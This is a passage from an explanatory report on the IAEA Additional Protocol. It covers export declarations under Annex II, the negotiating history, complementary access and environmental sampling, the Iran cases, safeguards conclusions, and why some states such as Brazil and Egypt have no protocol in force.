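| Exports and imports of unrefined uranium and thorium for non-nuclear use | By 15 May, covering the previous calendar year | The same |
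| Exports of Annex II equipment and material | Within 60 days of the end of the quarter | The same |
| Confirmation of an Annex II import | Within 60 days of a request from the IAEA | The same |
| Plans to process certain waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 180 days before the work begins | The same |

A state with nothing to report should still submit the form. The IAEA asks states to write "Nothing to declare" after a quarter without listed exports, so that the agency can tell a lack of exports from a late declaration.

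Declarations are yearly, so if a factory starts making rotor tubes in January, its government does not have to declare this until May of the following year, sixteen months later. The protocol therefore improves the agency's understanding of a country's industry over time, but it gives poor early warning of a fast-moving programme.

### One export, from shipment to confirmation

Annex II lists the equipment and non-nuclear material whose export a state must report. Suppose that on 10 February a company ships four primary coolant pumps for a reactor. Its government has already licensed the sale under the suppliers' guidelines, and the exporting and importing countries both have an Additional Protocol in force.

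The shipment falls in the quarter that ends on 31 March, so the exporting government has until 30 May, 109 days after the pumps left, to declare it. The government must give the identity and quantity of the items, the place where the buyer will use them and the date of export. On the IAEA's form, the pumps are item 1.7 of Annex II, and the guidelines suggest adding the manufacturer's name and serial numbers.

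The importing government has to report the pumps only if the IAEA asks it to confirm what the exporter has declared. If the agency asks on 15 June, the reply is due by 14 August, about six months after the pumps left. The reply gives the arrival date or the words "not received".

A mismatch could have several causes. If the importer reports that the pumps were not received, the ship may have been late or the goods may be stuck in customs, but someone may also have diverted them on the way. If the importer confirms three pumps instead of four, there may be a clerical error or a missing pump. The most revealing case may be one in which both governments confirm that all four pumps reached the stated address, but the importer has never declared a reactor there.

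The IAEA must let the state explain before drawing any conclusion. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the agency can ask to visit the place where the importer received the goods. The IAEA therefore wants the confirmation to be specific enough to support such a request.

The system depends most on the exporter. If the exporting state has no protocol, it has no duty to declare the pumps. The importer then has no duty to confirm the sale either, because importers only have to confirm information that an exporter has provided. If only the importer lacks a protocol, the agency still learns of the sale. Goodman and Stern point out in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2023) that such reports can tell the agency about countries on which it has little other information.

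A government also cannot declare a shipment it does not know about. Goodman and Stern recall that Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, said in 1997 that the protocol would oblige states to have some export control mechanism, if only to know what was entering or leaving the country. The protocol does not specify which sales a government must refuse, but a government without working export controls would struggle to comply with it.

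### Why most dual-use exports go unreported

Annex II is an old version of the suppliers' Trigger List, and nearly everything on it is equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. A precision lathe may need an export licence under the dual-use guidelines, but the exporter's government does not have to report the sale to the IAEA. Most of the industrial goods that Iraq bought for its centrifuges in the 1980s would not appear in an export declaration today.

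The IAEA's staff originally wanted to cover dual-use goods. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the negotiations from the official records. The staff's first two drafts required states to report export licences for "nuclear-related dual use equipment and material", and actual exports and imports where figures were available. The third draft, which went to the governments' negotiating committee in 1996, no longer mentioned dual-use goods and only allowed the IAEA's board to specify further equipment later.

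The history does not give a reason for that change, but governments had already resisted a much less demanding proposal. In early 1992 the staff proposed that states with comprehensive safeguards report their stocks, production, exports and imports of sensitive nuclear equipment. Japan opposed the proposal, Canada objected to reporting production, and the United States objected to reporting both production and stocks. Within months, the staff dropped production and stocks from the proposal.

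Developing countries accepted a reporting scheme in February 1993 on the understanding that it was voluntary and involved no verification. They also wanted it on record that using the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list did not mean they approved of the group, to which they did not belong, and that changes to the list would not apply until the IAEA's board had agreed to them. The Additional Protocol later made this kind of reporting compulsory for states that accept the Protocol, and adopted the scheme's list as Annex II.

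### What else states refused to declare

The committee that negotiated the protocol met between July 1996 and April 1997 and accepted Annex II almost without discussion. Germany asked the committee to accept the list unchanged, and the IAEA's staff argued that experts had never discussed any list in greater detail. The delegates spent much more time on Annex I, which was new and covered private companies that nuclear regulators did not normally supervise.

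States argued longest over materials with both military and civilian uses, above all tritium. This radioactive form of hydrogen increases the power of advanced nuclear weapons and is also used in luminous watches and runway lights. Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria wanted states to declare plants that extract tritium, while Japan, Canada and France insisted on leaving it out. Japan argued that a country needs an atomic bomb before it can make a hydrogen bomb, so a system that prevented the first would also prevent the second.

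That argument was a weak reason for keeping tritium off the list. Australia and its allies replied that tritium was also used in boosted fission weapons, which they thought a competent first-time weapon builder could make. The IAEA's staff wanted to know about tritium for another reason. In practice, it comes from reactors, so its presence indicates that there is nuclear material somewhere. Even if a state declared all its known uranium, tritium that it could not otherwise have made would reveal an undeclared reactor.

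The case for omitting beryllium, a light metal that reflects neutrons, was stronger. The United States, Japan and others pointed out that a reactor designer could use other materials for the same purpose, including water, so knowing who made beryllium would not reliably identify who was making nuclear material. Boron-10, which absorbs neutrons, caused a similar dispute. The final text omits both materials, as well as tritium and enriched lithium, which is used to make tritium.

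States also resisted the staff's request for each factory's annual production and capacity. Brazil considered these figures sensitive and thought a state should be able to withhold them, and Belgium warned that companies would not want to reveal their actual production. The United States wanted both figures, because a factory with capacity far above its declared production might be supplying an undeclared plant. Germany replied that rough estimates would be enough to show such a gap. The compromise was to ask for the "scale of operations". Rosenthal and colleagues found no discussion of what this term meant, only agreement that the data did not have to be precise.

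Many countries did not license equipment imports, so their governments had no ready record of them. Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain also proposed deleting the requirement to report imports, while Austria wanted importers to report where goods had gone and how they would be used. The compromise was a duty to confirm a specific shipment when the agency asked. Governments did not have to set up a new system of import records, but the agency depended on the exporter for its first information about a sale.

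The IAEA's staff said it would also be useful to know which export licences governments had refused. The final text does not require states to declare refusals, and it gives the IAEA no right to see the denial notices that suppliers exchange.

Many of these objections reflected a fear that the IAEA would leak commercial secrets. There had been no known breach, but Japan noted that the agency would soon hold far more confidential information. Article 15 therefore requires the agency to strictly protect such information, including through rules for its staff and procedures for dealing with leaks.

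### What partly fills the dual-use gap

The protocol covers some uses of dual-use goods, but not their sale. Suppose a factory imports a machine that winds carbon fibre into tubes. Neither the exporting nor the importing government has to report the machine to the IAEA. The state has nothing to declare if the factory uses it to make golf clubs, but if the factory starts making centrifuge rotor tubes, Annex I requires the state to declare the location and scale of the work. The research provisions can apply earlier, while engineers are testing designs without uranium.

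This approach spares the owners of thousands of ordinary machines from reporting, and it gives the agency roughly what it needs if the state is honest. But a state that wants to hide a rotor workshop will not declare it, and without export reports the agency may not know that the machine exists.

The committee's chairman urged states to tell the agency voluntarily about tritium, beryllium, boron-10 and similar items, which the protocol did not require them to declare. The committee accepted the statement without objection, but the statement did not oblige states to report. The older voluntary scheme has also faded. According to Goodman and Stern, 35 states and the European Union had committed to it by 2022, but few had submitted reports. Even full participation would have provided little information on dual-use goods, because the scheme uses a list of equipment made for nuclear purposes.

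The agency's own analysis is probably more useful. Its staff check export declarations against importers' confirmations, and check both against public trade data and information about companies' purchases. If several reliable sources indicate an export of Annex II equipment that the seller's government has not declared, the official responsible for that country can ask in writing for an explanation. Goodman and Stern report that timelines built from trade and procurement data have sometimes shown when an activity started or stopped, and sometimes contradicted what the agency had been told. They do not name the countries, so it is hard to judge how often this happens.

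Dual-use goods are harder to assess because analysts have no export declaration to check them against. A purchase of fibre-winding machines matters only if it does not fit the state's other declarations, and it may have a plausible civilian explanation. Trade statistics can also be too coarse. Tritium, for example, had no customs code of its own when Mayhew (2022) examined the problem in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, so its trade was difficult to follow in public data.

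### How the lists can change, and why they have not

The negotiators expected technology to make the annexes outdated, so Article 16 provides a short procedure for amending them. The IAEA's board sets up an expert working group, open to any member state, and decides on amendments after receiving the group's advice. No parliament has to ratify an amendment, which takes effect four months after the board's decision and, as Mayhew (2023) explains, automatically updates the annexes of every Additional Protocol.

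Several governments had been unwilling to give the board this power. Spain and Mexico wanted approval from the General Conference, where all IAEA members sit, because they did not always have a seat on the board. Egypt and Syria wanted each state to approve changes for itself. The IAEA's staff and Germany warned that individual approval would be cumbersome, and Germany added that it would leave different states with different lists. Belgium proposed the open working group as a compromise, so that every member could give its views but none could veto the board's final decision.

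Goodman and Stern report that by 2023 nobody had formally proposed an amendment to either annex, and none appears to have been adopted since. The closest attempt came between 2005 and 2007, when a committee on strengthening safeguards considered a proposal to look at updating the lists. Mayhew writes that many saw the committee as political rather than technical, and that it could not agree on any recommendation.

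Annex II therefore still reflects the Trigger List of the mid-1990s. Goodman and Stern trace it to the April 1994 version, and Rosenthal and colleagues trace it to the October 1995 version. They probably differ because the board made separate updates to the voluntary scheme. The last update, in March 1996, adopted a newer definition of nuclear-grade graphite. The suppliers have since revised their list many times.

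The two lists now differ widely on graphite. Under Annex II, a state reports exports of reactor graphite only if they exceed 30 tonnes to one country within twelve months. The suppliers' 2023 text controls any shipment of more than one kilogram. If a company sends 25 tonnes to a reactor builder and sells no more to that country that year, it needs a licence that meets the conditions for nuclear exports, but its government does not have to report the sale to the IAEA.

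Annex II also names six kinds of reactor component, compared with ten on the Trigger List. Unlike the suppliers' controls, it does not cover drawings, training or software, so a government could license the transfer of a complete centrifuge design without having to include it in its quarterly export declaration.

Some gaps come from the original wording. Annex II exempts "zero energy" reactors, which are designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. Mayhew objects that the annex does not explicitly cover thorium reactors, because they produce no plutonium, although thorium yields uranium-233, which is also usable in weapons. Under an explanatory note, a reactor designed to run continuously at significant power does not qualify for the exemption, however little plutonium it makes, but small thorium reactors could still fall outside the list. Mayhew also wants states to declare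 particle accelerators that drive nuclear reactions, citing a Swedish report that estimated one such system could produce three to four kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

The delay has made updating the list harder. Goodman and Stern write that a process meant to be simple now looks like "a significant hurdle", since the first update would have to cover nearly three decades of changes at once. Governments may also be cautious because an amendment would take effect automatically, and each would have four months to change its reporting rules. Goodman and Stern suggest first updating the voluntary scheme's list, which does not require the Article 16 procedure. Willing states could then test the newer list before the board made it compulsory, much as they did in the 1990s.

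The board could also add dual-use goods to Annex II. During the negotiations, Belgium proposed limiting export reports to items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, and the United States objected that this would depend too much on what the exporter believed. Mayhew notes that the drafters deliberately left Annex II open to other kinds of equipment. The board could therefore add machine tools or frequency changers without a new treaty, but governments would have to accept the kind of reporting that the IAEA's staff had removed from the draft before the negotiations began.

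## What inspectors may visit and what they can conclude

In a state with an Additional Protocol, an IAEA inspector checking the reactors at a site like Iraq's Tuwaitha can ask to see any other building there, sometimes with only two hours' notice. These visits, called complementary access, go beyond the routine inspection of declared nuclear material. Articles 4 to 10 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) set the rules for them.

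Article 4 forbids the agency to check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't work through a country's list of buildings and factories one by one. Each visit needs a purpose the protocol recognises, and the permitted purposes depend on the kind of place.

### Which places are open, and at what notice

Inspectors have the most freedom on a nuclear site. They can visit any place there to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities, even if they have no reason to suspect that place. The same applies to uranium mines, stocks of unrefined uranium and some other material outside normal accounting. Inspectors can also visit a closed plant to confirm that the state has decommissioned it.

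The agency can visit other declared locations, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts or a laboratory that does enrichment research without uranium, only if it has a question to resolve. For example, the state's declaration might look incomplete or conflict with other information. The agency normally has to let the state explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

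The IAEA can also name a place that the state has never declared, again to resolve a question or inconsistency. The place could be a private warehouse or a military base, since the protocol exempts neither.

| Place | Reason for the visit | Minimum notice | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Selective check for undeclared work | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another inspection there | No alternative |
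| Mines and stocks of unrefined uranium | Selective check for undeclared work | 24 hours | No alternative |
| Declared factories and laboratories outside nuclear sites | A question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Other means, without delay |
| A place the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Sampling at adjacent locations, or other means |

In exceptional cases, notice on a site can be less than two hours. Staff would have little time to dismantle machinery but could still remove documents or a small container. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit. Inspectors come during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Officials may accompany them but not delay them.

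The alternatives in the last column apply when a state is "unable" to provide access. This probably helps governments whose constitutions restrict searches of private property. The state must still make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency, for example by providing factory records or letting inspectors take samples just outside the fence. A state that is unwilling to provide access cannot use these alternatives, but the text includes no guidance on how to tell the two apart.

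The protocol also limits some of the ways a state can delay a visit. A state has three months to reject a newly appointed inspector, after which the inspector is automatically accepted. If the inspector needs a visa, the state must issue one within a month of the request, and it must be valid for multiple entries over at least a year. Without the visa requirement, a state could delay an inspection by weeks even when the protocol requires only 24 hours' notice.

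### What inspectors may do there

On a nuclear site, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, take environmental samples, and apply seals that show whether anyone has opened a door or container. At a mine or uranium store, they can also count items, sample the material, and check records of its quantity and origin. At a factory that makes rotor tubes, they can examine production and shipping records, which may show that it has made more tubes than the state's other declarations account for.

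Inspectors have the narrowest rights at a place the IAEA itself has named. They first collect environmental samples, and they may inspect the place visually and measure radiation only if the results do not resolve the question. The drafters gave the agency a way to test a suspicion anywhere in the country without giving it a general right to search.

Within 60 days of the visit, the agency must tell the state what it did. If it was pursuing a question, it must report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

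### From a cotton swipe to a single particle

Environmental sampling can detect nuclear work after the equipment has been removed. When a plant handles uranium, tiny amounts escape through valves, filters and open containers and settle as dust. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles that settle on nearby surfaces.

An inspector puts on clean gloves, opens a sealed kit and wipes a small cotton cloth over places where dust collects, such as ledges, pipes and ventilation grilles. The inspector double-bags the cloth so that it can't pick up uranium from anything else. The inspector takes several swipes at each place and changes gloves between places. The agency labels the samples with codes so that the laboratories don't know which country they came from.

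The samples go first to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where staff screen them for radioactivity. The agency can send them on to other laboratories, which reduces the risk that one laboratory's mistake will lead to a false accusation. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its network for environmental and nuclear samples has 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission. These countries include the United States, Russia and China, so the system does not rely on a single government's scientists.

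A laboratory can dissolve the whole swipe and measure the average composition of its uranium, but the average may hide a few highly enriched particles. Suppose a swipe carries 10,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90 percent. The enriched particle raises the average share of uranium-235 only from about 0.72 to 0.73 percent.

Particle analysis avoids this problem. Technicians draw the dust off the cloth onto a small disc and look for individual particles that contain uranium. In one common method, an ion beam knocks atoms off a particle, and a mass spectrometer sorts them by weight and counts them. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure the share of each isotope. A particle whose uranium is 90 percent uranium-235 cannot have come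 from natural rock, because the proportion of that isotope in natural uranium is almost constant.

The particles are also hard to remove because they are so small. They stick to surfaces, lodge in cracks and paint, and travel on shoes and clothing. Cleaning spreads some of them to new places. If a room holds a million particles and a cleaning crew removes 99.9 percent, a thousand remain, and inspectors may need only a few. Stripping a building to bare concrete works better, but satellite images may show the work, and an unusually clean room is itself suspicious.

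A uranium particle does not show who enriched it or when it arrived at the place where inspectors found it. The highly enriched particles that inspectors found in Iran in 2003 came largely from second-hand centrifuge parts that had been contaminated in Pakistan before Iran bought them through Khan's network. Measuring how much of a particle's uranium has decayed into other elements can show when it was last purified. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists age measurements for uranium and plutonium among its highest priorities for outside support.

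### Uranium at three undeclared places in Iran

In 2018, Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two more undeclared places, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for about seven months, although the protocol it was then applying allowed access on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors visited both places in 2020, according to an IAEA (2024) report to the agency's board.

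The samples from all three places contained particles of processed uranium. Iran still maintained that it had declared everything its safeguards agreement required. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the board that this claim was inconsistent with the particles (IAEA, 2024).

At Varamin, inspectors found particles sixteen years after Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses the site as a former pilot plant for processing uranium, which operated from 1999 to 2003. In a June 2025 statement to the IAEA board, Grossi said the three places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. He also said Iran had tried to clean them up and had not given technically credible explanations.

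The case is good evidence that environmental sampling can expose a false declaration, but weaker evidence that the agency can find a hidden plant in time or on its own. The work had ended more than fifteen years before the visits, and a government with a large intelligence service supplied the lead at Turquzabad. Sampling is much more useful for investigating a suspected place than for deciding where to look next.

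### How a state can protect its secrets

Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, in which it and the IAEA agree on ways to limit what inspectors see. The state may want to protect companies' commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help someone build a weapon. The last reason matters because inspectors come from many countries and could otherwise learn how to design a centrifuge.

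Suppose a declared rotor-tube workshop shares a building with a company that makes secret aircraft parts. The government could ask the company to cover its machines, switch off computer screens and put away drawings, and could agree with the agency on a route through the building. Inspectors would still take swipes and measure radiation near the covered machines if they needed to do so to answer their question. The government can warn the agency about such places in advance by marking them in its declaration.

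Managed access can change how the agency carries out a check but cannot prevent it. The arrangements must still let inspectors obtain "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". This compromise is workable partly because uranium leaves physical traces, so an inspector can test a covered machine for uranium dust without learning how the machine works. Secrets are harder to protect when the design itself is the evidence, as it may be with a new kind of centrifuge.

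Article 7 does not give either side the final word if they disagree about a particular cover or route. The dispute can go to the IAEA's board, which can call for urgent action under the underlying safeguards agreement, but this takes much longer than the two hours in which inspectors might have hoped to see the room.

### Why wide-area sampling needs approval

The IAEA can take samples at a location it names, such as a warehouse, and in the immediate surroundings. Wide-area sampling would cover a set of places across a region, for instance with air filters spread over a province, to look for a plant whose location the agency does not know. Under Article 9, the agency may not ask for wide-area sampling until its board has approved the technique and the procedures, and the agency has consulted the state.

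The board has not given that approval. The technical doubts are reasonable. A reprocessing plant may release radioactive gases that travel far, but a centrifuge plant releases very little uranium, so a network dense enough to find a small one could be very expensive. Wind would also complicate every result. Sampling a whole province is politically difficult too, because it looks much more like the "fishing expeditions" that governments opposed before the protocol than sampling one named place to answer a question about it.

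As a result, the agency has to find its suspects by other means.

### Combining declarations, images and visits

A group of IAEA specialists evaluates each state. Where a state has a protocol, they compare its declarations with the results of inspections, environmental samples, commercial satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and other open sources.

They also analyse the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. It might divert highly enriched uranium from a declared store, misuse a declared enrichment plant, or build a secret one. For each route, they estimate how long the state would need, given its industry and technical knowledge. The IAEA calls routes of two years or less "near term", those between two and five years "medium term", and longer ones "long term". It puts more effort into short routes and those that involve the most sensitive material or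 processes.

Suppose a state with several research reactors declares no enrichment work. Analysts find papers its engineers wrote about very fast rotors, and trade data suggest that a local company has bought carbon fibre and vacuum pumps. A satellite image shows a new building with a large power supply on the edge of a nuclear site. Each fact has an ordinary explanation, but together they justify a closer look.

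If the building is inside the declared site, inspectors can enter it the next time they come to check the reactors. If it is outside, the agency normally asks the state for an explanation, then requests access to take samples if the answer doesn't resolve the question. Clean swipe samples would make uranium enrichment there less likely but would not rule out a workshop that had not yet received any uranium.

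The agency has been making these evaluations more uniform. By mid-2025 it had applied a revised method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. It can make fewer visits because it chooses them more carefully and now does some of its monitoring with cameras and remote sensors. The agency also uses machine learning to sort open-source information and review surveillance images.

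### Two different conclusions

For most states, the agency's yearly finding takes one of two forms that differ by one word. The narrower form is that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It means the agency has checked the material it knows about and found no sign that the state diverted it.

The broader conclusion is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To reach it, the agency must also find no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. It does this only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, because without the protocol it lacks much of the information and access it needs.

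Nuclear Engineering International reported the conclusions for 2024, the latest year with a full published breakdown by type of agreement:

| Type of state | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards and a protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive safeguards and a protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
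| Comprehensive safeguards without a protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material | 15 | No conclusion |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| The five NPT nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

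For 2025, the agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with protocols, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A continuing evaluation is not an accusation, since the agency may be waiting for better declarations or may not yet have enough experience of a state whose protocol is new.

A state that receives the broader conclusion may also face fewer routine inspections. For example, if inspectors have good reason to think that it has no secret reprocessing plant, they can check its spent fuel less often. The agency can move such a state to "integrated safeguards", which Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) describes as the best combination of measures under both agreements for the available resources. In 2024 the agency applied them in 71 of the 75 states, according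 to a newsletter from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

### How many visits, and at what cost

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. The agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images, up from 1,768 in 2023, according to IAEA figures for that year. Field verifications fell slightly over the same period, from 3,136.

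Complementary access visits are a small share of IAEA verifications, most of which are ordinary inspections and checks of plant designs. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 complementary access visits among that year's 3,011 verifications, or about one in sixteen. There were 140 in 2017. Because there are so few visits for so many countries, their value depends heavily on how well analysts choose the locations.

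According to an IAEA brochure, more than 275 inspectors together spend over 14,000 days a year in the field. The IAEA's accounts for 2024 show total expenses of €747.8 million, which also covers work on reactor safety, medicine and farming. Member states' compulsory contributions came to €423.3 million. Nuclear verification has usually taken somewhat more than a third of the regular budget, which would be roughly €160 million. That is more than €10,000 for each day in the field, although the money also pays for laboratories, equipment and analysts in Vienna.

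The regular budget pays for core work such as inspections. The agency increasingly depends on voluntary contributions from governments for new equipment and better laboratories. In its 2026 list of priorities, it describes its budgets as "strained".

### What a clean result can prove

Critics of the broader conclusion object that failing to find a secret plant does not prove none exists. Inspectors visit a tiny fraction of a country's buildings, and a careful government could hide a small workshop far from any declared site. Iraq's clean record before 1991 gave other governments false confidence.

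The IAEA describes its aims as "credible assurances" and deterrence "through the risk of early detection", and does not claim to offer proof. The broader conclusion means the agency has looked for undeclared material with all the methods available to it and found no sign of any. A government planning a secret programme has to consider that a single satellite image, shipping record or particle could expose it.

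If the IAEA finds no hidden plant in a country, how reassuring that is depends on how likely it would be to find one that existed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its neighbour has a hidden plant. If the agency would find such a plant nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. If it would find the plant only half the time, the chance falls to about 2.6 percent. The agency sets internal detection targets for each state but does not publish them, so other governments have to estimate its detection rate from its past record.

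The conclusion also covers only nuclear material and activities. It gives much less assurance about work that needs neither uranium nor plutonium, such as designing a bomb's firing system on a computer.

The agency withholds the conclusion when it cannot do the necessary checks, even if it has no reason for suspicion. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because, according to the European Union, conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The agency had found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

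## Which states accept the Additional Protocol, and what happens when one stops

The IAEA can draw its broader conclusion only about states that have an Additional Protocol in force, and the NPT does not expressly require states to have one. At their 2010 review conference, the treaty's parties agreed that concluding a protocol is each state's sovereign decision, but that a protocol is legally binding once in force.

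The IAEA's board approves the text of a state's Additional Protocol, and the state then signs it. The protocol enters into force either on signature or when the state tells the agency that it has completed its own legal procedures, which often include a vote in parliament. A state still waiting for that vote can apply the protocol provisionally.

Leaving is much harder once the protocol is in force. The model text has no withdrawal clause, and the safeguards agreement it supplements lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT. To drop its protocol lawfully, a government would need the IAEA's consent or have to leave the NPT on three months' notice. A government that has signed the protocol but not brought it into force can stop applying it far more easily, as Iran has done twice.

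### Who has a protocol in force

At the end of 2024, 143 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Excluding the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and India, 137 states had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* gives the same figure, 73 percent of the 188 states without nuclear weapons. Another 47 had only the comprehensive agreement, and four had neither.

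The total has barely changed since. The IAEA counted 144 protocols in mid-2025, 138 of them in states with comprehensive agreements. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, still gave 144 in September 2026. The states that joined in 2023 and 2024 were São Tomé and Príncipe, Bolivia and Timor-Leste, but none of them has much of a nuclear industry, and the states that matter most to inspectors are harder to persuade.

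| State | Protocol at the end of 2024 | Nuclear activity |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | None | Power reactors and uranium enrichment |
| Egypt | None | Research reactors, with power reactors under construction |
| Saudi Arabia | None | A research reactor without fuel, and plans for power reactors and enrichment |
| Syria | None | A suspected secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 |
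| Iran | Signed in 2003, not in force | Enrichment and a power reactor |
| Belarus | Signed in 2005, not in force | Power reactors |
| Malaysia | Signed in 2005, not in force | A research reactor |

Malaysia signed the Additional Protocol two years after centrifuge parts that a Malaysian company had made for Khan's network were seized. Nearly twenty years later, it still had no duty to declare a factory making such parts. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have no Additional Protocol.

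### Why Brazil and Egypt refuse

Brazil and Egypt object that the protocol adds to the duties of states that have already given up nuclear weapons, while the states that have them do little in return. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil made it formal policy to accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament.

Brazil also wants to protect its technology. Its navy developed the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the machines, and the two sides agreed that inspectors would check the pipes and valves around them instead. A protocol would go further by requiring Brazil to declare the workshops that make the rotors. Brazilian officials also point to the country's joint inspection agency with Argentina.

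Egypt's main complaint is about Israel, which never joined the NPT and runs a reactor at Dimona outside safeguards. In 1995 Egypt accepted the treaty's indefinite extension, and the parties adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. More than thirty years later, there is no such zone. Egypt can reasonably conclude that it gave up its leverage too early, and an Additional Protocol would be another concession that it could not easily take back.

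Egypt belongs to the Arab Group. At the 2026 review conference, the group's spokesman described the protocol as voluntary and a sovereign decision (UN Transcripts, *Main Committee II*, 2026). He also complained that NPT parties face stricter safeguards than states outside the treaty, and opposed any further exemptions from the suppliers' rules like India's.

The complaint about unequal treatment is accurate. Inspectors look for secret weapons work in Egypt but do not inspect Israel's weapons. But accepting the protocol would mainly reassure Egypt's neighbours, and refusing it does Israel very little harm. The neighbours have some reason to want reassurance, because in 2004 and 2005 the IAEA found that Egypt had failed to report some uranium and past experiments. Egypt attributed this to a different reading of its obligations.

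Commercial secrecy is the weakest objection to the protocol. Japan, Germany and South Korea have large nuclear industries with valuable secrets, and all three have had protocols in force since 2004 or earlier. The protocol also lets a state shield sensitive equipment during a visit, much as Brazil did at Resende. Argentina and Brazil have a better argument in their joint agency, because each country has a strong interest in catching the other cheating. But the agency keeps accounts of declared material and has no general right to search for undeclared plants.

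Linking acceptance of the protocol to disarmament makes sense as a bargaining position, since a state can offer its consent only once. So far, the nuclear-weapon states have not changed their disarmament policies to persuade Brazil or Egypt to accept it, and refusing has done both countries little harm. The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines do not require a protocol for a reactor sale, so Egypt has been able to buy four power reactors from Russia.

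### The protocols of nuclear-armed states

All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have Additional Protocols, which partly answers the complaint about unequal treatment. But inspectors have no reason to search for a secret bomb programme in a state that openly has nuclear weapons, so these protocols mostly help the IAEA learn about other countries.

Britain's original Additional Protocol, signed in 1998, also involved Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency. A new one entered into force on 31 December 2020 as Britain left Euratom. The model text covers a state's entire nuclear industry, but Britain's declarations concentrate on work done with or for non-nuclear-weapon states, and on exports to them. If a British laboratory helps a foreign partner develop a reprocessing method, for example, Britain should tell the IAEA. Britain does not have to describe its warhead programme,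 and it can withdraw material from safeguards for reasons of national security.

The American protocol follows the model more closely but has a national security exclusion, which lets the United States withhold information and refuse access. Britain and the United States are already known to have nuclear weapons, so neither could use these exceptions to hide that. But a British or American company whose work falls within the exceptions faces a lighter burden than a German competitor.

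India's protocol, which entered into force in July 2014, is even more limited. It mainly requires India to report nuclear exports and to make visas and communications easier for inspectors. It omits the model's provisions on research, mines and factories, and it gives inspectors no complementary access. It also bars the IAEA from interfering with nuclear work outside India's safeguards agreement, including the country's weapons programme.

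India's promise to adopt a protocol helped it obtain an exemption from the suppliers' rules in 2008. India kept the promise, but the suppliers had not specified what the protocol had to contain. If a condition of sale required only that the buyer have a protocol, India's text would satisfy it as well as Japan's. This matters less for the suppliers' rule on enrichment plants, which also requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement that India does not have.

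### Iran's first protocol, 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear experiments for about eighteen years. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran suspended enrichment and, on 18 December 2003, signed an Additional Protocol. It did not ratify the protocol but promised to act as if it were in force.

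For a little over two years, IAEA inspectors could visit centrifuge workshops and other places in Iran that held no nuclear material. Iran also declared its nuclear-related research, manufacturing and mines. The arrangement was voluntary, so the IAEA had no treaty right to continue it if Iran withdrew.

The comprehensive safeguards agreement was a stronger tool for the IAEA's board. Under the agency's statute, the board reports any state it finds in non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The board can also cut off technical help, and the IAEA's General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights on the board's recommendation. But only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

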